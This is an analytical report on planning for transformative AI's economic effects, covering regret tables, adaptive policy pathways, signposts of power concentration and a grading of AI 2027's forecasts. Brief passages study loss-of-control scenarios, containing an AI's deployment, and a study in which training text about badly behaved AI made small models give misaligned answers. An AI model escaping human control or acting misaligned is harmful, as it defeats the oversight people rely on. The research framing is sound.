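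A combination that fails the test can still be dangerous. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that versions of the method without probabilities are a problem when the aim is to avoid underestimating a risk. A society with weak courts and a few powerful AI owners might be unstable and last only five years, but that could be long enough for somebody to seize power.

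## Which policies hold up across the branches, and which signs tell the branches apart?

A government has to choose its policies before it knows which of four futures is coming: shared plenty, plenty under narrow control, shared scarcity or scarcity under narrow control. Experts disagree about how likely each one is, so officials can't tell which policy would have the best average result. Some planners therefore look for a policy that does tolerably well in all four.

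### Looking for the futures where a plan fails

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making to find policies that hold up across many possible futures. Analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast and look for the futures in which the plan would fail (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, 2013).

The decision-makers first agree on their goals, their options and the main uncertainties. Analysts then use a computer model to test a plan hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, and look for conditions shared by the runs in which the plan fails. The decision-makers change the plan to cope with those conditions, weigh the change's benefits against its drawbacks, and test the plan again.

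A water agency in Southern California had a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures, and in about 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Three conditions together caused the high costs: at least 10% less rain, less of that rain soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. If any of the three was missing, the plan did fairly well.

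RAND's study of terrorism insurance is closer to the problem of AI, because one of the main uncertainties was a political choice. After the September 2001 attacks, the American government promised to cover part of insurers' losses from very large attacks. Before renewing the promise in 2007, Congress wanted to know whether it saved taxpayers money. That depended partly on how much a future Congress would pay to property owners who had no insurance. Two government agencies assumed it would pay them nothing, and concluded that the programme cost money. RAND tried every level of compensation from 0 to 100% and found that the agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other level.

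Analysts can therefore consider a range of political decisions that other people might make without estimating how likely each one is, but they still need a model of each decision's effects. Nobody has a reliable model of how a public wealth fund would affect courts or elections, so planners working on AI have to start with something much cruder.

### A table of regrets

A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does there than the best policy for that future. In this example, a government can wait and rely on existing taxes and benefits, pay everyone a transfer that the legislature votes on each year, or build a public wealth fund that the constitution protects. Each policy has an illustrative score out of 10 for how well ordinary people do, with its regret in brackets.

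| Policy | Shared plenty | Plenty under narrow control | Shared scarcity | Scarcity under narrow control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 10 (0) | 1 (5) | 6 (0) | 0 (3) | 5 |
| Transfers voted each year | 9 (1) | 3 (3) | 5 (1) | 1 (2) | 3 |
| Protected public fund | 8 (2) | 6 (0) | 4 (2) | 3 (0) | 2 |

Waiting works best in the two shared futures, because a government that answers to voters can act later and avoids taking precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Under narrow control, rulers have little reason to act later, and they can cancel a yearly transfer more easily than empty a protected fund.

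The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that people who can't assign probabilities should choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. By that rule, the fund is the most robust of the three policies.

Someone who is confident about the future may still prefer to wait. If *p* is the chance of shared plenty and the other three futures are equally likely, the average scores of waiting and the fund are:

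waiting = 10*p* + 7(1 − *p*)/3

fund = 8*p* + 13(1 − *p*)/3

Waiting does best on average only if *p* is above one half. Transfers never do better on average than both waiting and the fund, whatever the probabilities of the four futures, because in each future their regret is at least as large as the average of the other two policies' regrets.

Under Savage's rule, adding an option nobody would choose can change the winner. Suppose officials add a rationing scheme that scores 10 in shared scarcity and 0 everywhere else. The fund's regret in shared scarcity rises from 2 to 6, while the largest regret for both waiting and transfers is now 5. The fund therefore ranks last of the original three, although its scores haven't changed. Counting the futures in which a policy does acceptably well, as RAND did with the water plan, avoids this problem. If a score of 3 is acceptable, the fund passes in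 all four futures, transfers in three and waiting in two, with or without the rationing scheme.

The fund's lead also depends on how well it is protected. If unaccountable rulers could raid the fund as easily as they could cancel a transfer, it would score 3 and 1 under narrow control, the same as transfers. The largest regret would then be 1 for transfers and 2 for the fund. A constitutional clause needs courts to enforce it, and courts are among the first things such rulers would want to control, so the 6 is probably the most doubtful number in the table.

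The most serious flaw is that the table leaves out any effect a policy may have on which of the four futures arrives. Suppose shared plenty has a 60% chance and the other three futures are equally likely. Waiting then averages 6.9 and the fund 6.5. If waiting gives the owners of AI time to buy political influence, and this cuts the chance of shared plenty to 50%, waiting averages 6.2. Even a drop to 54% would put the fund ahead. But a fund that ministers controlled directly might, like oil money, make narrow control more likely.

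### Changing course at an agreed sign

A government can also start with one policy and switch later. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes an approach in which planners commit to a few early actions and decide in advance which signs will make them change course. The paper applies it to water management in the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands.

Any policy may eventually stop meeting its goal. A dike, for example, is no longer high enough once the sea rises past a certain level. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call this an adaptation tipping point. Planners estimate where the tipping points are, list the policies that could replace the current one at each, and draw the possible routes like lines on a metro map.

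Monitoring cut the number of failures in the Californian water plan from about 120 to about 30, even though the agency's first steps were the same. In the version RAND tested, the agency compared its projected supply and demand every five years and acted if the gap passed a set size. The agency chose to add more recycling and storage of water from wet years, which brought the number down to 25.

With AI, a fall in the labour share might not show up early enough to act on. In the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the labour share in the United States falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. If it fell steadily from 2026, it would lose almost 4 points a year. A government that needed two years to set up a fund, and wanted it running before the labour share reached 50%, would have to start when the share was still about 57.5%. By then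 the share would have fallen only 2.5 points, which could easily come from a change in accounting. If the decline sped up as AI improved, there would be even less warning.

Some American proposals already tie policies to thresholds for job losses. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends measures such as training grants and wage insurance at roughly 5% unemployment, expanded unemployment insurance at 10%, and options such as a basic income or a sovereign wealth fund at unprecedented levels. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which draws on 26 games about economic crises caused by AGI, recommends emergency spending powers that take effect once job losses pass a threshold.

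Unemployment may rise too late to be a good trigger. Imas, summarising his work with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, expects AI to affect wages before employment. According to Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?*, knowledge workers' wages are flat in the middle scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues and fall by more than 10% in the extreme one. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages and the labour share, but it names its stages after unemployment. A public stake is worth most if people get it while they can still bargain for it, but Anthropic leaves sovereign wealth funds to the last stage. It proposes letting existing investment accounts hold stakes in AI companies earlier, at 5% unemployment.

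### What "no-regrets" means to AI planners

The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, unions and civil society groups, ran a workshop in Washington in July 2026 with the Windfall Trust, which helps governments prepare for AI's economic effects. The 46 participants looked for "no-regrets" actions, which would be worth starting in 2026 whichever of two futures arrives by 2030.

Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* describes two futures, Slow and Fast. In Slow, AI improves at a decreasing rate and mostly affects knowledge work. People get fewer hours and less secure contracts, but unemployment stays low enough that politicians see no emergency. In Fast, AI and robotics improve faster than they do now, jobs disappear more quickly than new ones appear, and the gains go rapidly to asset owners. A government that waited for unemployment to reach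 10% before acting might never act in Slow.

Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that the proposals with more support for the United States included taxes on wealth from AI, wider collective bargaining, more generous unemployment insurance, and public services that don't depend on having a job. In the discussions about other countries, participants favoured both open-source models trained on local data and worker protections in government contracts. Some American participants opposed giving the government a stake in leading AI companies, a policy close to the one that came out best in the table of regrets.

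Workshop participants also disagreed about automatic triggers. Some groups wanted a law that would expand unemployment insurance when a measure crossed a set level. Others replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis. The United States has had an automatic trigger since 1970, in a federal programme that extends unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high and rising. But Congress has had to pass emergency extensions in most recessions, partly because the trigger worked too slowly. This suggests that a legislature can agree on a trigger in advance and still set it badly.

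Slow and Fast differ mainly in the speed of AI progress. An action that works in both could still fail under a government that ignores its voters, because neither scenario tests that. *Economic Policy for AGI*, from Google DeepMind, has a similar limit. It uses a group of AI agents to assess 24 policies across levels of disruption from mild job losses to a world without work. It recommends a "least regret" strategy based on a negative income tax, under which people with low incomes receive money from the tax system. The tax could work at many levels of unemployment, but a legislature could repeal it as easily as any other transfer.

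Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) include concentrated power in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They ask what a government must be able to do in a crisis, such as cut off an AI system's computing power, rather than which crisis is most likely. Britain's pandemic planning shows why this could help. Influenza topped the country's list of pandemic risks for years, and its preparations didn't allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without having symptoms.

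Their scenarios cover power concentration, loss of control over AI, and AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks. In the power concentration scenarios, they vary whether somebody intends the outcome, whether that actor has legal authority, and whether AI acts without human approval. They then judge whether each government capability would be relevant in each scenario, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help, and what harm it might do.

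A capability counts as "no-regret" in a scenario if it helps at least moderately and doesn't do serious harm. This is a looser test than zero regret, which none of the three policies in the table achieves across all four futures. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came out near the top under most of the rules tested. But when only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis counted, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system led with 32%. Coordination seems to help a little in almost all scenarios but rarely to be decisive.

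Mengesha and colleagues treat these rankings as tentative, because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They also found that governments would struggle more to improvise a response to power concentration or loss of control than to biological or cyber attacks. In one power concentration scenario, no capability was indispensable, which they think could mean that the scenario isn't an acute crisis. The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might be such a case.

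This method assumes a competent government that wants to respond. If the head of government is the one seizing power, a better-coordinated executive makes the seizure easier. For those scenarios, planners would need to ask what courts, legislatures and junior officers must be able to do without the executive's permission. The method also doesn't include guidance on when to invest in a capability, so planners would have to get signposts from another source.

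### Six signposts

A signpost is a measurable sign that one branch is becoming more likely than another. It is most useful if somebody already publishes it regularly and a plausible value would change a decision.

Counting the layoffs that employers blame on AI is not a reliable way to tell the branches apart. American employers attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, nearly double the total for 2025, but the Partnership on AI notes that some companies may be using AI as an excuse to reverse earlier overhiring.

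Three official or academic sources cover ownership and institutions better. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, publishes estimates of who owns the country's wealth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the labour share. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate each country's elections, courts and civil liberties, and combines the ratings into a liberal democracy index from 0 to 1. The thresholds in the table are illustrative, and all the readings are for the United States.

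| Variable | Signpost | Source and frequency | Favours the better state | Favours the worse state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Company shares held by the poorer half (about 1% of the total) | Federal Reserve, quarterly | Rises above 5% | Stays near 1% |
| Ownership | Labour share | Bureau of Labor Statistics, quarterly | Holds steady, or falls while the poorer half gains shares | Falls by more than a point a year with no such gain |
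| Institutions | Liberal democracy index | V-Dem, yearly | Holds steady or rises | Falls by 0.1 within three years |
| Energy | Price and shortfall in the capacity auction | PJM, usually at least once a year | Price below the cap, with enough capacity | Price at the cap, with a shortfall |
| Legitimacy | Share of people more concerned than excited about AI (52%) | Pew Research Center, roughly yearly | Falls below 40% | Rises above 60% |
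| Legitimacy | Data centre projects that opponents block or delay (45 in the second quarter of 2026) | Data Center Watch, quarterly | Falls below 20 a quarter | Stays above 75 a quarter |

Shared plenty and plenty under narrow control would look almost the same in the last three rows, because energy is plentiful and people accept the system in both. Only the ownership and institutions rows could distinguish them. People notice their electricity bills every month, but few would notice a fall of 0.1 in an index published once a year. A government could therefore drift towards narrow control while most of the signs voters see were improving.

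The index relies on experts' ratings, which may partly reflect their mood. Andrew Little and Anne Meng found that more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little worldwide decline over a decade in which experts' ratings fell. So a planner should check a falling score against events, such as a government disobeying a court.

Suppose a planner gives shared plenty a 60% chance and each of the other futures about 13%, so waiting has the lowest average regret in the table. Then the index falls by 0.1, which the planner thinks is three times as likely under narrow control as in a shared future. The chance of shared plenty drops to about 39%, and the two futures under narrow control rise to about 26% each. The average regret is now 2.1 for waiting and 1.0 for the fund, so this single reading switches the planner's choice from waiting to the fund. A smaller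 fall that was only slightly more likely under narrow control would not have changed the choice.

A government escaping accountability might also interfere with the figures. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. Sources the government doesn't control, such as V-Dem, offer some protection. But none of the six signposts measures how many people would have to refuse an order for it to fail, which is the most direct sign of concentrated power. A legislature could start to measure this by requiring the armed forces and police to report each year which decisions they have handed to AI and how many people must still approve the rest.

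## Do scenarios improve judgement about the future?

So far, the evidence that scenarios and signposts lead to better government decisions is thin. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most of the literature explains how to run an exercise and asserts that it works, but few studies back this up rigorously. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, found that much of the evidence came from practitioners, whose accounts are often biased.

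Shell's use of scenarios in the 1970s is the best-known success story, but the evidence for it is weak. Early in the decade, Pierre Wack's team told Shell's managers to imagine a sudden jump in the oil price. When Arab producers cut supplies in October 1973, Shell reportedly adapted faster than its rivals. The main source for this is the people who ran the exercise, and nobody knows how Shell would have done without the exercise. Companies also have little reason to report that their scenarios were useless.

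### What have researchers measured?

In 2023 Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette published a review of reviews in the journal *Futures* on the types of scenario planning and their effectiveness. Any such review depends on the measures used in the underlying studies, which often relied on what participants said about themselves. Before and after a workshop, managers in a typical study fill in a questionnaire about how they make decisions or how well their organisation learns. People who have just spent two days at a workshop may well say they learned a lot, even if their decisions don't improve.

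The European Environment Agency collected 52 studies that evaluated scenarios, but still reported a shortage of research on their influence. It also found that good scenarios can fail to affect policy if nobody in the organisation supports them. In computing, Barnett and colleagues identified five purposes for which researchers use scenarios, including finding out what users want and anticipating threats, but not making forecasts more accurate.

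In experiments reported in 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that people who worked through several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is an improvement if their ranges were too narrow before. A 2013 experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made students less likely to change their decision when the same choice was worded differently. Evidence from real companies is weaker. A 2001 study of British water companies and IT consultancies found only tentative signs that scenario planning was linked to performance, and any link might exist because companies that plan carefully are better run in other ways too.

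The most direct test comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training, and scored their forecasts of world events. Forecasters with probability training did better than those with scenario training. But most of the questions had answers within a year, so the result may not hold for longer-range uses of scenarios, such as a finance ministry thinking about the 2030s.

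### How detail misleads

Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing, although it can only make the story less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983 with a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. They were wrong, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

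Professionals made the same mistake of judging a detailed scenario more likely than one of its parts. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the two events together. Two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone, but the combination seemed more likely because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

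Asking for counts instead of percentages can make this error less common. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about heart attacks in percentages, 65% of people gave the combined event a higher figure than one of its parts. When they asked how many of 100 men would fit each description, only 25% did. Counts are harder to use for the future of AI, which will happen only once.

Suppose a scenario has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is:

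0.8^8 ≈ 0.17

A reader could find every step in a scenario convincing and still be wrong to expect the whole scenario to happen. Even if each of eight steps is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all eight happen is only 43%.

But 17% is the chance of that particular story, and its ending may be much more likely. If three other mutually exclusive routes, each with a 10% chance, lead to the same ending, the ending has a 47% chance. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one takeover story and concludes that concentrated power is improbable is also making a mistake.

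### When all the futures seem likely

Tetlock found a related problem when he gave experts scenario exercises about the futures of countries such as Canada and Japan (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). After imagining in detail how various outcomes might come about, the experts raised their probabilities for many of them, so the total exceeded 100% even though only one outcome could happen. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most susceptible, probably because they could see the merits of every story.

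Someone who reads four vivid AI futures might give each a 40% chance, for a total of 160%. An easy precaution is to ask readers to divide 100 points among the four futures and a fifth option for anything else.

Tetlock's result is compatible with Schoemaker's because scenarios can make someone less confident in a single expected future and also make too many alternatives look likely. Whether scenarios help depends on how confident the person was to begin with. Wright, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Scenario Planning and Foresight*, note that foresight tools can improve managers' mental models but also narrow what they anticipate.

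Many planners would reply that scenarios are for preparation, so the odds don't matter. The Government Office for Science calls its AI scenarios "not predictions". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar case. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is.

This is a fair reply to the complaint that a scenario didn't come true. But a government still needs odds, because it can't prepare equally for everything. In the earlier table of regrets, waiting beat the public fund on average only if shared plenty had more than a 50% chance. A frightening story could push an official's private estimate below 50% without anyone writing that estimate down.

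### Testing the British scenarios

The Government Office for Science revised its 2023 scenarios because so much had changed. According to its 2026 report, the length of software tasks that AI systems could complete half of the time had risen from about 4 minutes to about 12 hours. Capital spending by the largest technology firms had more than doubled in two years. DeepSeek had released its cheaply trained model, and American policy had shifted from safety towards growth.

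Despite all this, the team decided that its five uncertainties still covered the main questions, and kept them with small changes. This is only weak evidence that it chose them well, because it is hard to imagine events that would have proved the set wrong. The team gave no probabilities and expects the real future to mix elements of every scenario. Departments have used the scenarios widely, which is evidence of demand. A better test of whether the scenarios improve judgement would compare policies that departments checked against them with similar policies they didn't check.

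### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains dates and numbers. AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, began with its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, it compared the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario. On average, real progress was about 65% as fast. The table gives some of these findings and two from an August update.

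| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the leader, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
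| Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |

The 65% is an average of category scores, which kept computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 individual predictions, from dominating the result. A plain average of all 15 would have been 75%. One of the lowest scores was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this score was low mostly because the team had changed its mind about the starting level.

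*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) put progress at 70 to 90% of the story's pace and used 75% to project forwards. In the story, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the pace that takes 1.75/0.75 ≈ 2.3 years, which moves the date to about August 2027. The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't prove that progress sped up, because the update also dropped some old predictions from the average, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

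If events move more slowly than AI 2027 describes, the forecast hasn't necessarily failed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one co-author placed the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

In November the same team reached a very different conclusion. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the story. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. They now expect AI to become able to replace all of a company's human researchers during 2027, unless somebody deliberately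 slows its development.

Outsiders can't check the main evidence for this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company redacted the most important data as proprietary. METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could reliably complete grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because it hasn't released the same level of detail. Both findings may be accurate, since AI could be improving quickly on well-specified tests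 and slowly on messy work.

### Has anyone scored the political predictions?

Predictions about AI capability get most of the attention, but the AI Futures Project's biggest error by August was about how much the public would care about AI, although the project suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this. It also counts as a miss its prediction that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects, which didn't happen. In this small sample, the project's predictions were worse on politics than on technology.

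*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the others as undecided. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, was about who has access to AI.

The State of AI Report, a yearly survey of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. In one partial hit, public opposition to American data centres became a campaign issue as predicted, but the forecast also included an effect on the 2026 election results.

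These scorecards include few predictions about who will own AI companies or how governments will tax them. Forecasters could make scorable predictions on the subject by estimating the 2030 values of the ownership signposts, such as the poorer half's share of company stock. A reader of the *AI 2027* grading on LessWrong noticed a similar gap in technical safety, where nobody can yet measure whether a model is "aligned" the way they can measure its performance on tests.

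Branching scenarios also claim that a different choice would have led to a different outcome, which scoring forecasts can't test because each country will follow only one branch. Brain's *Manna*, for example, implies that America would have ended up like his Australia if it had shared out ownership. The nearest substitute for observing the other branch is to compare countries, as Eibl and Hertog did with Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Researchers could do the same in the 2040s if some governments build public stakes in AI and others don't.

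### Why do decision-makers ignore forecasts?

Sarma and colleagues argue that being told an event has a 20% chance doesn't help an official who wants to know whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how soon AGI would arrive with and without an export ban, and combining the answers with scenarios.

They also describe a field without much of a track record. Few long-range forecasts about AGI have come due, so nobody knows whose probabilities to trust. Leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because AI systems reach the top scores. People with the same training, at the same organisation, look at the same data and disagree widely. (Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

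Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test the influential models, and past errors support their case. In a passage quoted on LessWrong, Scott Alexander writes that the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and what computing would cost, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. That error was enough to spoil an otherwise careful estimate. Independent testing requires data, though, and METR could see Anthropic's data only because the company gave it access.

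### Scenarios that change the future

A scenario can lead people to prevent what it describes. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary in 1983 that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a class of missiles. The film may have contributed, but he had other reasons to sign.

A scenario can also encourage a race. In the late 1950s American intelligence estimates suggested that the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. Fear of this "missile gap" helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency. By late 1961 satellite photographs had revealed only a handful of Soviet missiles, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

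The evidence about AI scenarios is mixed. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He had evidently not been persuaded that racing was the greater danger, although racing kills almost everyone in the story. On the other hand, the AI Futures Project testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 and called for an industry-wide pause when it published its November forecast.

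Earlier warnings about AI may have sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for years that advanced AI could kill everyone. In 2023, Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI by getting people interested in it. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through an event that Yudkowsky's institute organised.

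Scenarios may also affect how AI models behave, because developers train language models on text that includes stories about AI. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this in 2026 by training small models on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The largest models may respond differently. The AI Futures Project had written in 2025 that it wasn't worried about this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy.

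Since August the project has forecast only what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically possible. That lets the team warn governments without guessing whether they will listen, but it also makes the forecasts harder to grade. If companies slow down in 2027 and superintelligence doesn't arrive, the team and its critics could disagree about whether the warning worked or was never needed.
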